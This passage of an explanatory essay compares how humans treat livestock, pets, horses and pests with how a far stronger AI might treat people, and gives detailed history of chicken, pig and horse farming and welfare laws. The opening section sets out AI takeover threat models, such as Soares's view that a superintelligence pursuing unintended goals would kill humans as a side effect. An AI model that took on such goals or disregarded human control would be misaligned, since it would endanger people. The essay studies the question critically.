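# How humans treat livestock, pets, wild animals and pests, and what it suggests about life beside a far stronger AI

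## The comparison between animals and people beside a stronger AI

Humans decide what happens to most of the large animals on Earth and many of the small ones. They raise some for meat, keep some as pets, poison some as pests, and set aside land for a few. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have long looked to this record for hints about how people might fare beside a stronger AI. If engineers build a superintelligent AI, meaning one that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, people might be to it roughly what cattle, dogs or gorillas now are to people. Some writers find the comparison comforting, since many dogs live well. Others take it as a reason not to build such an AI.

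The argument has four steps:

1. Humans became far more capable than other animals. They could plan together, build tools and hand on what they learned.
2. Once the gap was wide enough, the fate of the other animals came to depend mainly on what humans wanted, and much less on what the animals did.
3. An AI could come to exceed humans by a comparable margin.
4. The fate of people would then depend mainly on that AI's goals.

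Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. He touched on the first step in an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, when he said that a chimpanzee's brain is very close to a human brain but humans can do a lot more. His point was about timing: someone watching the primates evolve would have struggled to say when one lineage was about to start building a civilization. The remark also bears on the third step. If a modest difference in brains went with an enormous difference in power, an AI might far surpass people without being wholly unlike earlier systems.

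The second step, that what humans want determines what happens to an animal, holds better for some animals than for others. Humans have long wanted to be rid of mosquitoes and have not succeeded. The step holds best for animals that are large, breed slowly and are easy to find, and people fit that description fairly well.

The fourth step reaches a conclusion about who decides, but leaves open what they will decide. The "gorilla problem" of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the best-known recent version of the argument, also concerns the loss of control. Forecasting the outcome requires a further premise about how the stronger side's goals would affect the weaker side. People base that premise on a particular animal, and the forecast depends heavily on which one they choose.

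### From horses and dogs to ants

Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, made the comparison in June 1863 in a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, signed Cellarius. In the letter, known as *Darwin Among the Machines*, he predicted that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected people to benefit, claiming that humans on the whole treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep with great kindness, and that even eating meat had added more to the animals' happiness than it had taken away.

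Butler trusted the machines because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their young. He thought this dependence would last until machines could reproduce by themselves, which he considered a remote prospect, though he noticed that machines already helped to make other machines. He then called for the destruction of every machine on Earth. It is hard to say how much of this he meant, since the letter also imagines a fertile union between two steam engines. Nine years later, in Butler's novel *Erewhon*, a fictional author attributes the consolation about horses and dogs to other people and scorns them for accepting "so dishonourable a future".

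Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the comparison its most quoted line. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a magazine article about an early robot, reports his fear that societies would hand their economies and defenses to computers and then be unable to take them back. Minsky said that switching off a country's defense system would be like cutting off its food supply and would leave the country at the mercy of the Russians. People would survive only as long as the machines allowed it: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." In context, the line is a warning, and becoming pets is one of the better outcomes.

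There are reasons not to rely on Minsky's authority here. He told Darrach that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, recalls that before a visit in 1993 a former associate of Minsky's begged him not to use any outrageous remark unless Minsky had made it three times. But the mechanism Minsky described, in which people depend on machines too deeply to safely switch them off, does not rest on his dates or his reputation. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, later used the same line to argue against hoping for a kindly AI, since pets are still pets even when their owners are kind.

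In *Profile of Claude Shannon*, an interview for the magazine Omni, Liversidge (1987) asked the mathematician who founded information theory whether robots would be complex enough to be friends of people. Shannon thought so. He saw no limit to what machines could do and could picture a time when "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* prints a slightly altered version of this under a headline that calls it a warning, but the article presents it as a picture of companionship, mutual love and respect. Shannon's remark doesn't commit him to either reading. Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, which draws on a visit in 1989, reports that he believed machines can think and doubted that they would take over.

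Within a few months, Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, speculated that AI might treat people as pets or as pests. Sophos' *Will artificial intelligence keep humans as pets* (2015) quotes his remarks to an Australian newspaper that March that thinking machines would "get rid of the slow humans" to run companies more efficiently, and that he had begun to wonder about being treated as a pet. Entis, in *The Future of AI Is 'Scary and Very Bad for People'*, reports that he asked whether people would be gods, family pets or "ants that get stepped on".

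By June Wozniak was more optimistic. *Apple's co-founder* (Snyder, 2015) reports that he told a technology conference in Texas that machines so intelligent would know they had to keep nature, and that humans are part of nature. ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* reports a different reason from the same event, that the robots would "realise they need us". In the first argument, a sufficiently intelligent machine looks after weaker beings because it understands that it should. In the second, it does so because they are useful, which Butler had argued a century and a half earlier, with a proviso that Wozniak leaves out. Wozniak added that he had started feeding his dog filet steak and chicken every night. Snyder's article also mentions Elon Musk, who had warned that a superintelligence would treat people like "pet Labradors".

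Soares does not find the comparison with pets very useful. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) he said that the machines would not hate people "per se". He argued that they would pursue objectives nobody intended, that most objectives are easier to reach in a transformed world, and that most transformations would kill everyone, because humans can live only within a narrow band of conditions. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) he likewise describes human death as a side effect.

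The Bulgarian newspaper article *Експерт по AI спря да спестява за пенсия*, in 24 Chasa, which relays a New York Post story, adds that once an AI runs an automated economy and infrastructure of its own, people become superfluous to its goals, or even an obstacle to them. This answers Butler directly, because his proviso then no longer holds. Soares uses the comparison to argue for global limits on the development of AI, with room for narrow uses such as the search for new drugs.

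Animal advocates also use the comparison to argue for better treatment of animals. *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026), by the advocacy group Rise for Animals, quotes Soares on AI "treating humans like we treat any other animal", with the excuse that it's nothing personal. One of the news anchors interviewing him had given the example of putting down poison when she finds an ant in her kitchen, though she does not hate the ant. The group concludes that AI systems learn from human writing the rule that the more intelligent may use the less intelligent, and that people who fear the rule should stop applying it. The group offers no test of this, and human writing also contains many pleas for kindness to animals, which an AI would learn from too.

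Marina Bolotnikova, whom TIME names as the author of an essay in Vox, makes a more modest point. In the extract in beSpacific's *What if AI treats humans the way we treat animals?*, she observes that people justify caging and killing animals by their own superior intellect, yet hope an AI will treat them more generously than they have treated animals. That is a fair charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show what an AI would do.

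### Three outcomes and seven features

Fixed terms make it easier to compare cases such as pets and ants. In this section, the stronger party is the side that can decide the other's fate and has little to fear from it, and the other side is the weaker party. The stronger party can treat the weaker one in three main ways.

Care means the stronger party gives something up for the good of the weaker one. Exploitation means the stronger party keeps the weaker one alive, or harvests it, for what it yields. Elimination means the stronger party removes the weaker one from a place or from existence, whether on purpose or as a side effect. Elimination therefore includes both the anchor's poisoned ants and Soares's transformed world.

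Care and exploitation can look alike. A farmer who pays to feed and vaccinate hens helps them, but earns the money back from their eggs. A useful test is whether the spending would continue after the animals stopped producing. An animal can also fall under two of the three headings, as when a breeder who loves dogs sells puppies for a living. Many wild animals fall under none of the three at a given moment, because nobody has yet wanted anything from them or the land they live on.

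Seven features plausibly bear on which outcome an animal meets.

| Feature | What to look for in each case |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | What the animal provides that humans want: food, labor, data, company |
| Emotional appeal | The liking or sympathy the animal arouses through its looks, behavior, familiarity or likeness to humans |
| Interference | The cost the animal imposes by eating crops, killing livestock, spreading disease or occupying land |
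| Replaceability | How cheaply humans can get the same benefit from something else |
| Cost of restraint | What humans give up by holding back |
| Competition among humans | Whether those who hold back lose out to rivals who do not |
| Human advocates | Whether some people campaign, sue, pay or vote on the animal's behalf |

The first four describe the animal as humans meet it, and the others describe the humans. Quotable versions of the comparison mostly leave out the second group. Butler and Wozniak write as if "man" or "the robots" were a single agent with a single attitude, but one group of people may hunt an animal while another goes to court to stop them. Usefulness gives the stronger party a reason to keep the weaker one alive and also a reason to exploit it, so the robots could need people, as Wozniak hopes, and people could still have very bad lives.

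### How many animals, and how much they weigh

These outcomes affect very different numbers of animals. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who spoke on Clearer Thinking, estimates that humans now farm tens of billions of animals, and chickens make up most of the land animals among them. Laboratories use far fewer, about 192 million worldwide in 2015 according to Katy Taylor and Laura Rego Alvarez, who had to extrapolate for the many countries that publish no count. Nobody keeps a world register of pets, so their numbers are also estimates. The usual figures are several hundred million dogs and several hundred million cats, and they vary considerably depending on whether they include animals that roam without an owner. Corey Callaghan and colleagues estimated in 2021 that there were around 50 billion wild birds, with very wide margins of error.

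Comparing animals by mass gives a different picture from counting them. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018), by Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo, compares groups of living things by the carbon in their bodies. It estimates that livestock make up about 60% of the mass of all mammals, humans about 36% and wild mammals about 4%. Poultry make up roughly 70% of the mass of all birds, and wild species the rest. In 2023, Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated the total mass of wild land mammals at about 20 million tonnes, compared with about 390 million tonnes for people and 630 million tonnes for livestock.

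The size of an animal population is a poor measure of how well the animals live. By total weight, chickens have done better in the human age than any wild bird, but they have done so through exploitation. If humanity would "survive" beside a stronger AI, it therefore matters under which of the three headings.

### What one stronger species can show

Humans are a counterexample to the claim that great intelligence always brings care with it. They are the most intelligent species known, and most of them accept that a pig can suffer, yet they farm animals by the billion. Wozniak's first reason for hope, that the machines will be too smart not to look after people, therefore fails in the form he gave it. A defender can reply that humans are not intelligent enough, and that a far wiser being would act on what they only partly see. The animal record can neither refute nor support this reply, because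 it contains no being wiser than humans. The record also doesn't show that intelligence brings cruelty, since some people make real sacrifices to protect animals that will never do anything for them in return.

The cases can also suggest conditional rules, such as "humans tend to remove an animal that is in the way, has no use and has no human defenders". Following one animal through time gives better evidence for such rules. If horses stay the same while engines take over their work, a change in how people treat horses probably has something to do with their being replaceable. A comparison between horses and whales is weaker evidence, because the two differ in many other ways.

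A deeper problem is that humans are the stronger party in every case. We may learn a good deal from the nine cases about what makes humans generous or harsh, but rather little about how a different stronger party, such as an AI, would behave. The variation among human societies helps somewhat, since some eat animals that others keep as pets, but all humans have the same kind of body, a shared range of emotions and a long history of living with animals. The cases also influence one another, because a law or campaign that begins with one species can become the model for the next. The nine cases are therefore much weaker evidence than nine independent trials would be.

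Some of these rules would probably apply to an AI better than others. Interference and replaceability affect what an agent gains or loses, so they would matter to almost any agent that pursues goals with limited resources. The response to emotional appeal may be particular to humans, who soften at large eyes and playful young. An AI would not necessarily respond to people in a similar way, although its makers might try to build in such a response.

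The conclusion also depends on which animals are chosen. Butler, writing before factory farming existed, chose the horse and the dog and predicted benevolent rule, while the news anchor chose ants, which people poison. Any short list drawn from the written record will favor animals that people noticed, mostly large mammals, often ones whose fortunes changed dramatically. It will seldom include fish, insects killed by plowing, or species that vanished before anyone described them. Such a list probably overstates how often humans gave the weaker party any thought, which matters for Soares's version of the argument, in which the stronger party need not have thought about people at all.

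Even with an agreed list, the result depends on whether we count species or individuals. Counting by species gives dogs, whales and rats equal weight, so care can look about as common as the other outcomes. But if we count individuals, the typical bird or mammal in human hands is a farmed chicken.

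## How competition built the factory farming of chickens and pigs

Until the 1940s, most American chickens lived on mixed farms, where families also grew crops and kept a few cows and pigs. The birds ate scraps and spilled grain, and farmers kept them mainly for eggs. Meat was a by-product, and families ate the young males and the hens that had stopped laying.

By the Second World War, farmers had learned that vitamin D in the feed let chickens grow indoors all winter without sunlight. During the war the American government rationed beef and pork but not chicken, so people bought more chicken. In 1945 breeders began competing to produce a fast-growing bird with a thick breast in the "Chicken of Tomorrow" contest, backed by the supermarket chain A&P. *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* recounts that breeders crossed the winning lines to make the first commercial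 hybrids. In the 1950s a broiler, a chicken raised for meat, took ten to twelve weeks to reach market weight, and it now takes five or six.

Better feed and warmer barns could account for some of that gain. Martin Zuidhof and his colleagues at the University of Alberta isolated the effect of breeding by using two flocks the university had kept without breeding them for growth, one since 1957 and the other since 1978. They raised 180 chicks from each flock and 180 of a 2005 commercial strain, the Ross 308, on the same modern diet. After 56 days, the 1957 birds weighed 905 grams on average, the 1978 birds 1,808 grams and the 2005 birds 4,202 grams. The university attributes the difference to genetics, not hormones or steroids. The 2005 birds also needed about half as much feed per gram gained. Meat+Poultry, a trade magazine, reports that breast meat yield had risen by at least 79%.

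Fast growth can harm meat chickens. More muscle needs more oxygen, and in some birds the blood vessels of the lungs can't carry the extra flow, which strains the heart. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, a 2026 review, states that fast growth does not inevitably lead to this. Laying hens come from separate breeds and have a different problem. Their wild ancestor lays 10 to 15 eggs a year, according to G4Food's *Eliminarea cuștilor pentru găini*, while a commercial hen lays 266 on average. Some of the calcium for the shells comes from her bones, which then break more easily.

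### Pigs follow chickens indoors

Pigs moved indoors later than chickens, and faster. In *The Transformation of U.S. Livestock Agriculture*, a study for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), MacDonald and McBride (2009) measured the farm size at which half of national production comes from larger farms and half from smaller ones. Between 1987 and 2002, that midpoint rose by 60% for broilers and by 2,000% for pigs. It rose less for broilers because chicken farming had already gone through most of its change.

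*The U.S. Hog Industry* (Gillespie, Raff and colleagues, 2026), the department's newest account, reports that 329,833 American farms had at least one pig in 1982. By 2022 only 60,809 did, although the national herd had grown by 37%. Many of those remaining farms kept just a few pigs, and the 17,319 with 25 or more held 99% of the animals, an average of 4,248 each.

Most of these pigs never go outside. In 2020, 75% of the housing capacity for pregnant sows and 87% of the capacity for pigs in their last months before slaughter was in enclosed buildings with no outdoor access. Many pregnant sows live in gestation crates, metal stalls of about 14 square feet where they can stand up and lie down but not turn around. In 2021, on farms with at least 1,000 pigs, 58% of the sites that housed pregnant sows kept most of them in individual stalls or crates.

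### The technology treadmill

Competition could produce factory farming without anyone disliking pigs. In 1958 the American agricultural economist Willard Cochrane compared farming to a treadmill. In his account, one farmer first adopts a machine, feed or breed that lowers costs. That farmer supplies such a small share of the market that the price doesn't change, so the whole saving is profit. The neighbors then copy the change. Total output rises, and because people eat only a little more when food gets cheaper, the price has to fall a long way for the extra to sell.

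By then the early adopters' extra profit has gone. Farmers who never adopted are worse off than when they started, because their costs are the same but the price has fallen. They must adopt late or sell up, often to a neighbor who wants to expand. Then somebody finds another way to save money and the process starts again. Most of the gain goes to shoppers as cheaper food.

Gillespie and colleagues found that the cost of adding 100 pounds of weight to pigs fell by 45% between 1998 and 2020, after adjusting for inflation. Yet the average pig farm covered its total costs in only 13 of the 27 years from 1998 to 2024. Total costs include what the family could have earned elsewhere, so a farm could fall short without running out of cash, and the average farm covered its day-to-day operating costs every year. In 2020, farms that fatten pigs for slaughter spent about $86 per 100 pounds of gain if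 they had fewer than 2,000 animals and about $61 if they had 10,000 or more. The pandemic closed slaughterhouses that year, and the average farm in every size class failed to cover its total costs, but the small farms lost more than $26 per 100 pounds and the largest less than $3.

Cochrane's theory was about new technology in general, not the treatment of animals, but the same pressure acts on anything that changes the cost of raising a pig, including the space it lives in. The pressure sometimes helps the animal. Scheitrum and Schaefer (2021), in *Farm Animal Enclosure Requirements, Industry Concentration, and Supply Chain Dynamics*, note that producers heat hen houses, which makes the hens more comfortable and also makes them lay more eggs. They expect producers to adopt improvements that pay for themselves and resist those that don't. A farmed animal will then tend to get as much comfort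 as covers its cost, and a farmer who provides more has to find the extra money elsewhere.

Giving pigs more room can wipe out a farmer's profit, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a farmer sells 10,000 pigs a year at $100 each. Each pig costs $95 to raise, including $20 for the barn, so the farmer makes $5 a pig, or $50,000 a year. If the farmer keeps the same number of pigs but gives each one 50% more room, the barn cost rises to $30 a pig and the total to $105. At the same price, the farmer now loses $5 a pig.

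The farmer could ask $110 to make up for it. But the slaughterhouse can buy pigs from other farms at $100, and shoppers can't see or taste the difference in the pork, so the slaughterhouse buys from those farms. Going back to $100 could win the sale, but the farmer would lose $5 on each pig.

| | Before | One farmer gives more room | Every farmer has to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per pig | $95 | $105 | $105 |
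| Price per pig | $100 | $100 | $110 |
| Profit or loss per pig | $5 | −$5 | $5 |
| Profit or loss on 10,000 pigs | $50,000 | −$50,000 | $50,000 |

In the last column no rival can undercut the farmer, so the price rises until farms cover their costs again. Shoppers pay 10% more and probably buy somewhat less pork, so a few farms may still close. The pigs get their room in both of the last two columns, but the farmer stays in business to keep providing it only in the last one.

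The farmer in the example could also choose to act alone. An improvement in the pigs' welfare that cost $3 a pig would cut the year's income to $20,000, and some farmers would accept that. But their rivals would have more money for the next barn, and the kinder farmers would have less money in reserve when the price next dropped.

Real improvements in welfare can be expensive. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* compares today's fast-growing broiler with a slower-growing bird that breeders might choose for its welfare, which would take 56 days to reach 2.2 kilograms. The slower bird would need about 27% more feed energy by slaughter. It would also stay in the barn about three weeks longer, so the farmer could raise fewer flocks a year.

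### Farmers who don't own their animals

Many farmers couldn't give the animals they raise more room even if they had the money, because a company owns them. Under a production contract, the company supplies the chicks or piglets, the feed and the technical advice, and collects the animals when they have grown. The farmer supplies the barn and the labor. The company usually also chooses the breed and how many animals go into each barn. Scheitrum and Schaefer count about 25,000 contract farms raising broilers in the United States. In pig farming, Gillespie and colleagues found that contracts covered 40% of production in 1998 and 77% in 2020.

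Under a contract, the company carries the risk that feed prices will jump or meat prices will collapse, which matters a lot to farmers in an industry that loses money half the time. But the farmer usually borrows heavily to build a barn that has few other uses, and then depends on the company for the next flock.

Pig companies usually pay farmers an agreed fee, while chicken companies more often use a tournament. The company ranks all the growers who delivered birds in about the same week by how cheaply they turned its chicks and feed into live weight. Growers near the average get the base rate, those who did better get a bonus, and those who did worse take a cut. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the base rate is 6 cents a pound and the group's average cost to the company is 30 cents a pound. A grower whose birds cost 29 cents a pound might receive 7 cents, and one whose birds cost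 31 cents might receive 5.

Economists who defend the system point out that it protects growers from bad luck that affects the whole group, since a heat wave or a poor batch of feed raises everyone's costs without changing the ranking. It doesn't protect them from individual bad luck, such as a delivery of weak chicks. Because pay depends on rank, one grower's gain is another's loss. If every grower in the group halved the waste in their barns, the average would move and the typical grower would earn the same base rate as before, while the company kept the saving. Growers are on the same treadmill, with a cycle of a few weeks, and they have the least say over how the birds live even though they see them every day.

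### What farmers feel about the animals

People who raise livestock can feel attached to animals they intend to sell. The sociologist Rhoda Wilkie spent time with commercial and hobby farmers in northeast Scotland. In *Sentient commodities and productive paradoxes* (2005), she describes them as both carers and producers, who know that the animals they sell can feel. Those who worked with breeding animals tended to express some attachment, while those who prepared animals for slaughter tended to express detachment. An animal that broke the routine could become an individual to the worker and more than "just an animal".

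Wilkie later sorted these relationships into four degrees. In "attached attachment" the animal is almost a pet, as with hobby farmers who never intend to slaughter it. "Concerned attachment" is a bond with an animal that remains livestock. "Concerned detachment" describes the typical commercial farmer, who looks after the animals conscientiously but keeps an emotional distance. In "detached detachment" the animal is only a product.

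For *How Conflicted Are Farmers About Meat?*, Crawshaw and Piazza (2022) surveyed 72 British livestock farmers who ate meat, 99 pet owners who ate meat and 103 pet owners who avoided it. The farmers were as attached to their pets as the other two groups were to theirs, with a median score of 3.50 on a scale from 1 to 4. Their median attachment to a farm animal they knew well was 2.25. On a separate scale from 1 to 7 for commitment to the animal and a sense of connection with it, they scored 6.80 for the pet and 4.90 for the farm animal, still above the midpoint of 4.

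The farmers were also the least troubled by meat of the three groups. Crawshaw and Piazza think detachment helps keep them untroubled, but the evidence for this is weak. Farmers who felt more connected to their farm animals felt more conflict about meat, though the correlation was only 0.25. The correlation with the attachment score was weaker and not statistically significant. People who mind about slaughter may avoid becoming farmers. A farmer with hundreds of animals also has little time to get to know any one of them.

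The survey is also very weak evidence about chicken and pig farmers, because the only farm animals the farmers chose to describe were cattle and sheep, which often live outdoors and for years. Someone responsible for 20,000 broilers that go to slaughter in six weeks is probably less attached to them. The evidence therefore supports only a limited claim, that ordinary affection for animals is common among livestock farmers and has not kept the animals from slaughter. It doesn't show that most farmers are reluctant participants whom competition forces to act against their feelings, because few of these farmers reported much conflict.

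### Rules that bind every seller

A lone farmer can't afford to treat animals much better than competitors do, so reformers have tried to make all farmers change at once. From 2012 the European Union banned barren cages, the bare wire cages that had been standard for laying hens. Farmers may still use "enriched" cages, which must give each hen a nest, a perch, litter and at least 750 square centimeters. Only 600 of those square centimeters count as usable space, a little less than a sheet of A4 paper. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* reports that enriched cages still held about 135 million hens in 2025, or 34.5% of the EU's flock.

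California's first attempt shows why a rule has to cover competitors too. In 2008 its voters approved larger cages for hens, but the measure applied only to farms in the state. That would have put California's egg farmers in the middle column of the table, with competitors in other states free to undercut them. In 2010 the legislature extended the rule to all shell eggs sold in California, wherever the hens lived, and it took effect in 2015.

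Proposition 12, which voters passed in 2018 with 63% of the vote, applied the same method to pork. Pork sold in California may not come from the offspring of a sow that had less than 24 square feet of usable floor space, even if the farm is in Iowa. California buys most of its pork from other states, so the National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation sued. They argued that California was in effect regulating farms elsewhere, and that the Constitution leaves trade between the states to Congress. In May 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Supreme Court upheld the law, which treats farms inside and outside the state alike.

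The ruling left Congress free to override California, and opponents have pressed it to do so. The Save Our Bacon Act would stop states from imposing their own livestock standards on products from other states. The House included it in the farm bill it passed on April 30, 2026, but the version the Senate Agriculture Committee approved in September omits it. IBTimes UK's *'I Could Lose My Market'* (2026) reports that Congress was due to return on November 30 and still had to reconcile the two versions, and that Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

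Some farmers oppose the act, and some vets support it. Vet Times' *Farm Bill advances without controversial act amid welfare row* (2026) reports that the American Veterinary Medical Association backs the act because, it argues, Proposition 12's requirements lack a scientific basis and limit what vets can do for individual animals. Defenders of crates also argue that sows in groups fight and injure each other. Joe Maxwell, a Missouri pig farmer who opposes the act, gets about 5% more for pigs he sells in California. Farmers who have paid to convert now have a reason to defend Proposition 12, because it protects them from cheaper rivals.

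The Center for Humane Economy's *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026), a campaign fact sheet, argues that the state laws are a light burden. It says that California and Massachusetts, which has a similar law, together make up only 6% of the American pork market, and that over 45% of American pork already comes from farms without gestation crates. Pork producers, however, told the Supreme Court that California alone accounted for about 13% of national consumption. A farm without crates can also provide less than 24 square feet, as the producers' council pointed out in its lawsuit, where it put the share of the industry using any form of group housing at 28%.

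The next step in Europe is to ban enriched cages too. After 1.4 million people signed a petition against cages, the European Commission promised in 2021 to propose a law by the end of 2023, but missed the deadline. A draft leaked in November 2026, and the Commission plans to present its proposal on December 9. Existing farms would have twelve years to convert, possibly until 2040. The draft would also end, after five years, the egg industry's routine killing of about 330 million male chicks a year. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree. The Commission expects to propose rules for pigs by mid-2027. Britain has proposed phasing out enriched cages by 2032 but had not confirmed the date by November.

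The two sides' estimates of what this would cost are closer than they sound. Infobae's *Adiós a las gallinas enjauladas* (2026) reports a cost of €2.3 billion for Spain, from a 2024 study by CEU Cardenal Herrera University, and industry estimates of at least €10 billion for the whole EU. In the leaked draft, the added cost is about 0.3 euro cents an egg, and the shop price rises by roughly half a percent. The EU has around 390 million laying hens, which at 266 eggs each lay about 100 billion eggs a year, so €10 billion spread over twenty years comes to about half a cent an egg before interest. That is tiny for someone buying a box of eggs, but a farmer who has to borrow for a new barn faces a very large cost.

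### Where the rules fall short

If a country bans a cheap farming method but still imports products made that way, animals suffer elsewhere and local farmers lose sales. The leaked EU draft would therefore require comparable standards for imported poultry products. Enforcement will be hardest for dried and liquid egg, which food companies put in pasta, mayonnaise and biscuits. Shoppers can't help much with these products, because the EU's labels on how hens live generally cover only eggs in their shells.

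Scheitrum and Schaefer point to another drawback of California's cage rule, which is that it may favor large farms. Requiring bigger buildings raises the fixed costs of running a farm, and a large farm can spread those over more eggs. In 2014, the year before the larger cages became compulsory, the four biggest egg producers in California had 34% of the state's hens. Afterwards they had 68%, while the share of the top four in the rest of the country barely changed. Their model predicts such an increase, but with only one year of data from before the rule, they can't establish that the rule caused all of it. A law that frees farmers from one competitive pressure may also make small farms disappear faster.

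Company pledges work on the same principle as laws. When a restaurant chain promises to buy only cage-free eggs, all its suppliers have to convert, so none loses the contract by doing so. McDonald's met such a promise in the United States in 2024. Agroinformacion's *Se filtra la propuesta para prohibir las jaulas para gallinas* quotes campaigners who say that large food companies have made the switch in five years, and who argue that twelve years is therefore too long. But a pledge binds only the company that makes it, and nobody fines a company for missing its own deadline. Several American grocers have postponed or weakened their pledges.

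The most serious limit is which animals the rules cover. Proposition 12's extra floor space is for breeding sows, while the pigs that people eat are mostly their young, raised in ordinary pens. Broilers, by far the most numerous of these animals, generally live loose on the floor of a barn, so a ban on cages does almost nothing for them. The same European campaigners say that the main problems for broilers are crowding and fast-growing breeds, which the leaked proposal leaves alone. The reforms have gone furthest against the cruelty that is easiest to photograph, such as keeping animals in cages.

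### Shoppers, governments and planned economies

Competition among farmers can't be the whole explanation, because a rival takes the sale only if buyers prefer the cheaper meat. Scheitrum and Schaefer describe a "vote-buy gap", in which people vote for laws requiring better conditions but don't buy the products that already meet them. Voters may be hypocrites, or shoppers may be in much the same position as the farmer. A single shopper who pays extra changes almost nothing for the animals, while a law changes conditions for all of them and everyone pays. Someone can consistently want the law and buy the cheap pork until it passes. People who have given up meat can vote for the law but have no meat purchases to change.

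Governments have also made meat cheaper. The United States has long subsidized growers of corn and soybeans, the main feeds for chickens and pigs. In 2007 Elanor Starmer and Timothy Wise of Tufts University estimated that feed priced below its cost of production had saved the broiler industry about $1.25 billion a year between 1997 and 2005, though other economists think that removing the subsidies would have raised feed prices only slightly. Large farms also pass some of their costs on to the public, because they produce more manure than nearby fields can absorb and the excess pollutes air and water. But MacDonald and McBride found that removing manure cost large farms little compared with what they saved through their size, so making them pay for it would probably not bring back small farms.

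Factory farms also appeared in countries with very little competition, which is the strongest evidence that competition isn't necessary for them. In the 1970s, East Germany's planners built a pig complex near Eberswalde that held well over 100,000 animals, though no private rivals forced them to. They wanted a lot of cheap meat, some of it for export, and confinement was a cheap way to get it. Wanting the meat and caring little about the animals can therefore be enough to produce a factory farm. Competition also makes it hard for people who do care about the animals to act on their own.

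Chickens and pigs remained very useful to humans, interfered little with human life, and had no substitute as cheap and as well liked. The animals had some emotional appeal to the people who worked with them, but price mattered much more. Competition was intense, and a farmer who held back from factory methods alone faced ruin, although it would have cost little if all farmers had held back together. Human advocates improved some of the conditions, mainly by winning rules that applied to all sellers, but the animals are still kept for meat or eggs, and their treatment is still exploitation as this comparison uses the term.

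## What happened to horses when machines replaced them

Horses, unlike chickens and pigs, lost most of their usefulness to humans within about fifty years in the twentieth century, as engines took over pulling plows, wagons and carriages. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to *Reshaping the Landscape*, Olmstead and Rhode's (2001) economic history of the tractor. By 1960 it had fallen 88%, to about 3 million.

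The table pairs farm counts, reprinted in Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007), with Olmstead and Rhode's estimates of the share of farm pulling power that came from tractors.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Tractors' share of pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24.0 million | no estimate |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 65% |
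| 1950 | 7.6 million | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.1 million | 97% |

Estimates of the current US horse population differ widely. USDA's *2022 Census of Agriculture* found 2.4 million horses and ponies on farms, but it misses most people who keep a horse or two at home. The American Horse Council's *2023 Economic Impact Study* estimates 6.65 million horses in all. The council is a lobbying group, and Kilby points out that larger numbers help it with legislators. Still, there are almost certainly more horses in the United States now than in 1960.

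### Cars, trucks and tractors

Horses disappeared from the cities first. The number of horses off the farm fell from about 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925, mostly because cars and trucks replaced them.

Tractors took about four decades to replace horses on farms because they took over one task at a time. Early tractors could plow but could not weed between rows of growing crops. The Farmall, introduced in 1924, could do both, and rubber tires made tractors better at hauling in the 1930s. In 1940, 18.6% of farms still had both tractors and draft animals. In 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days, according to Csorba (1959), *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*.

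The number of animals off farms fell by about 3 million between 1910 and 1925, and the number on farms fell by nearly 24 million between 1918 and 1960. These figures suggest that tractors caused most of the decline, but they understate the effect of cars and trucks, which can't be cleanly separated from that of tractors. Farm horses also pulled wagons to town, and the USDA estimated that by 1944 motor vehicles were saving farmers 1.5 billion hours of hauling and travel a year, compared with 940 million hours that tractors saved in the fields. Farmers also lost the market for horses they had bred to sell to cities.

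### Fewer foals, then more slaughter

The number of horses fell in the 1920s mostly because people bred fewer of them. A foal took about three years to reach working age, so raising one made sense only if the grown horse would sell for more than it cost to rear. Between 1915 and 1925, the inflation-adjusted price of a grown horse fell by more than half. Olmstead and Rhode found that when the price of a grown horse fell by 10% relative to the cost of raising one and stayed there, the share of foals in the herd fell by roughly 7% to 9%.

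In its 1931 yearbook the USDA warned that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals needed each year to keep numbers steady. That shortfall of about 650,000 a year could account for nearly all of the decline in the farm herd, which shrank by an average of about 630,000 a year over the 1920s. The average age of the surviving animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, which Olmstead and Rhode attribute partly to the bonds people had with them.

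Slaughter became much more important later. In 1940, federally inspected plants killed about 19,000 horses and mules, equal to 6% of that year's fall in numbers. They killed more than 357,000 in 1952, and by 1956 slaughter equaled 49% of the year's fall. Most of the meat went into dog and cat food. Csorba's percentages are only a rough guide to slaughter's share of deaths. Some foals were still being born, so more animals must have died than the net fall shows, which makes the percentages too high. But his figures also leave out animals killed at plants without federal inspection, which makes them too low.

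Fewer people protected the wild horses on the western ranges. In *The Vanishing "Cayuse"*, a newspaper item, the USDA statistician C. L. Harlan wrote that a range horse had no value for riding or work but "some value when converted into chicken meat scrap or dog biscuit". Most states let local officials round up and sell unclaimed horses.

### Cruelty laws for working horses

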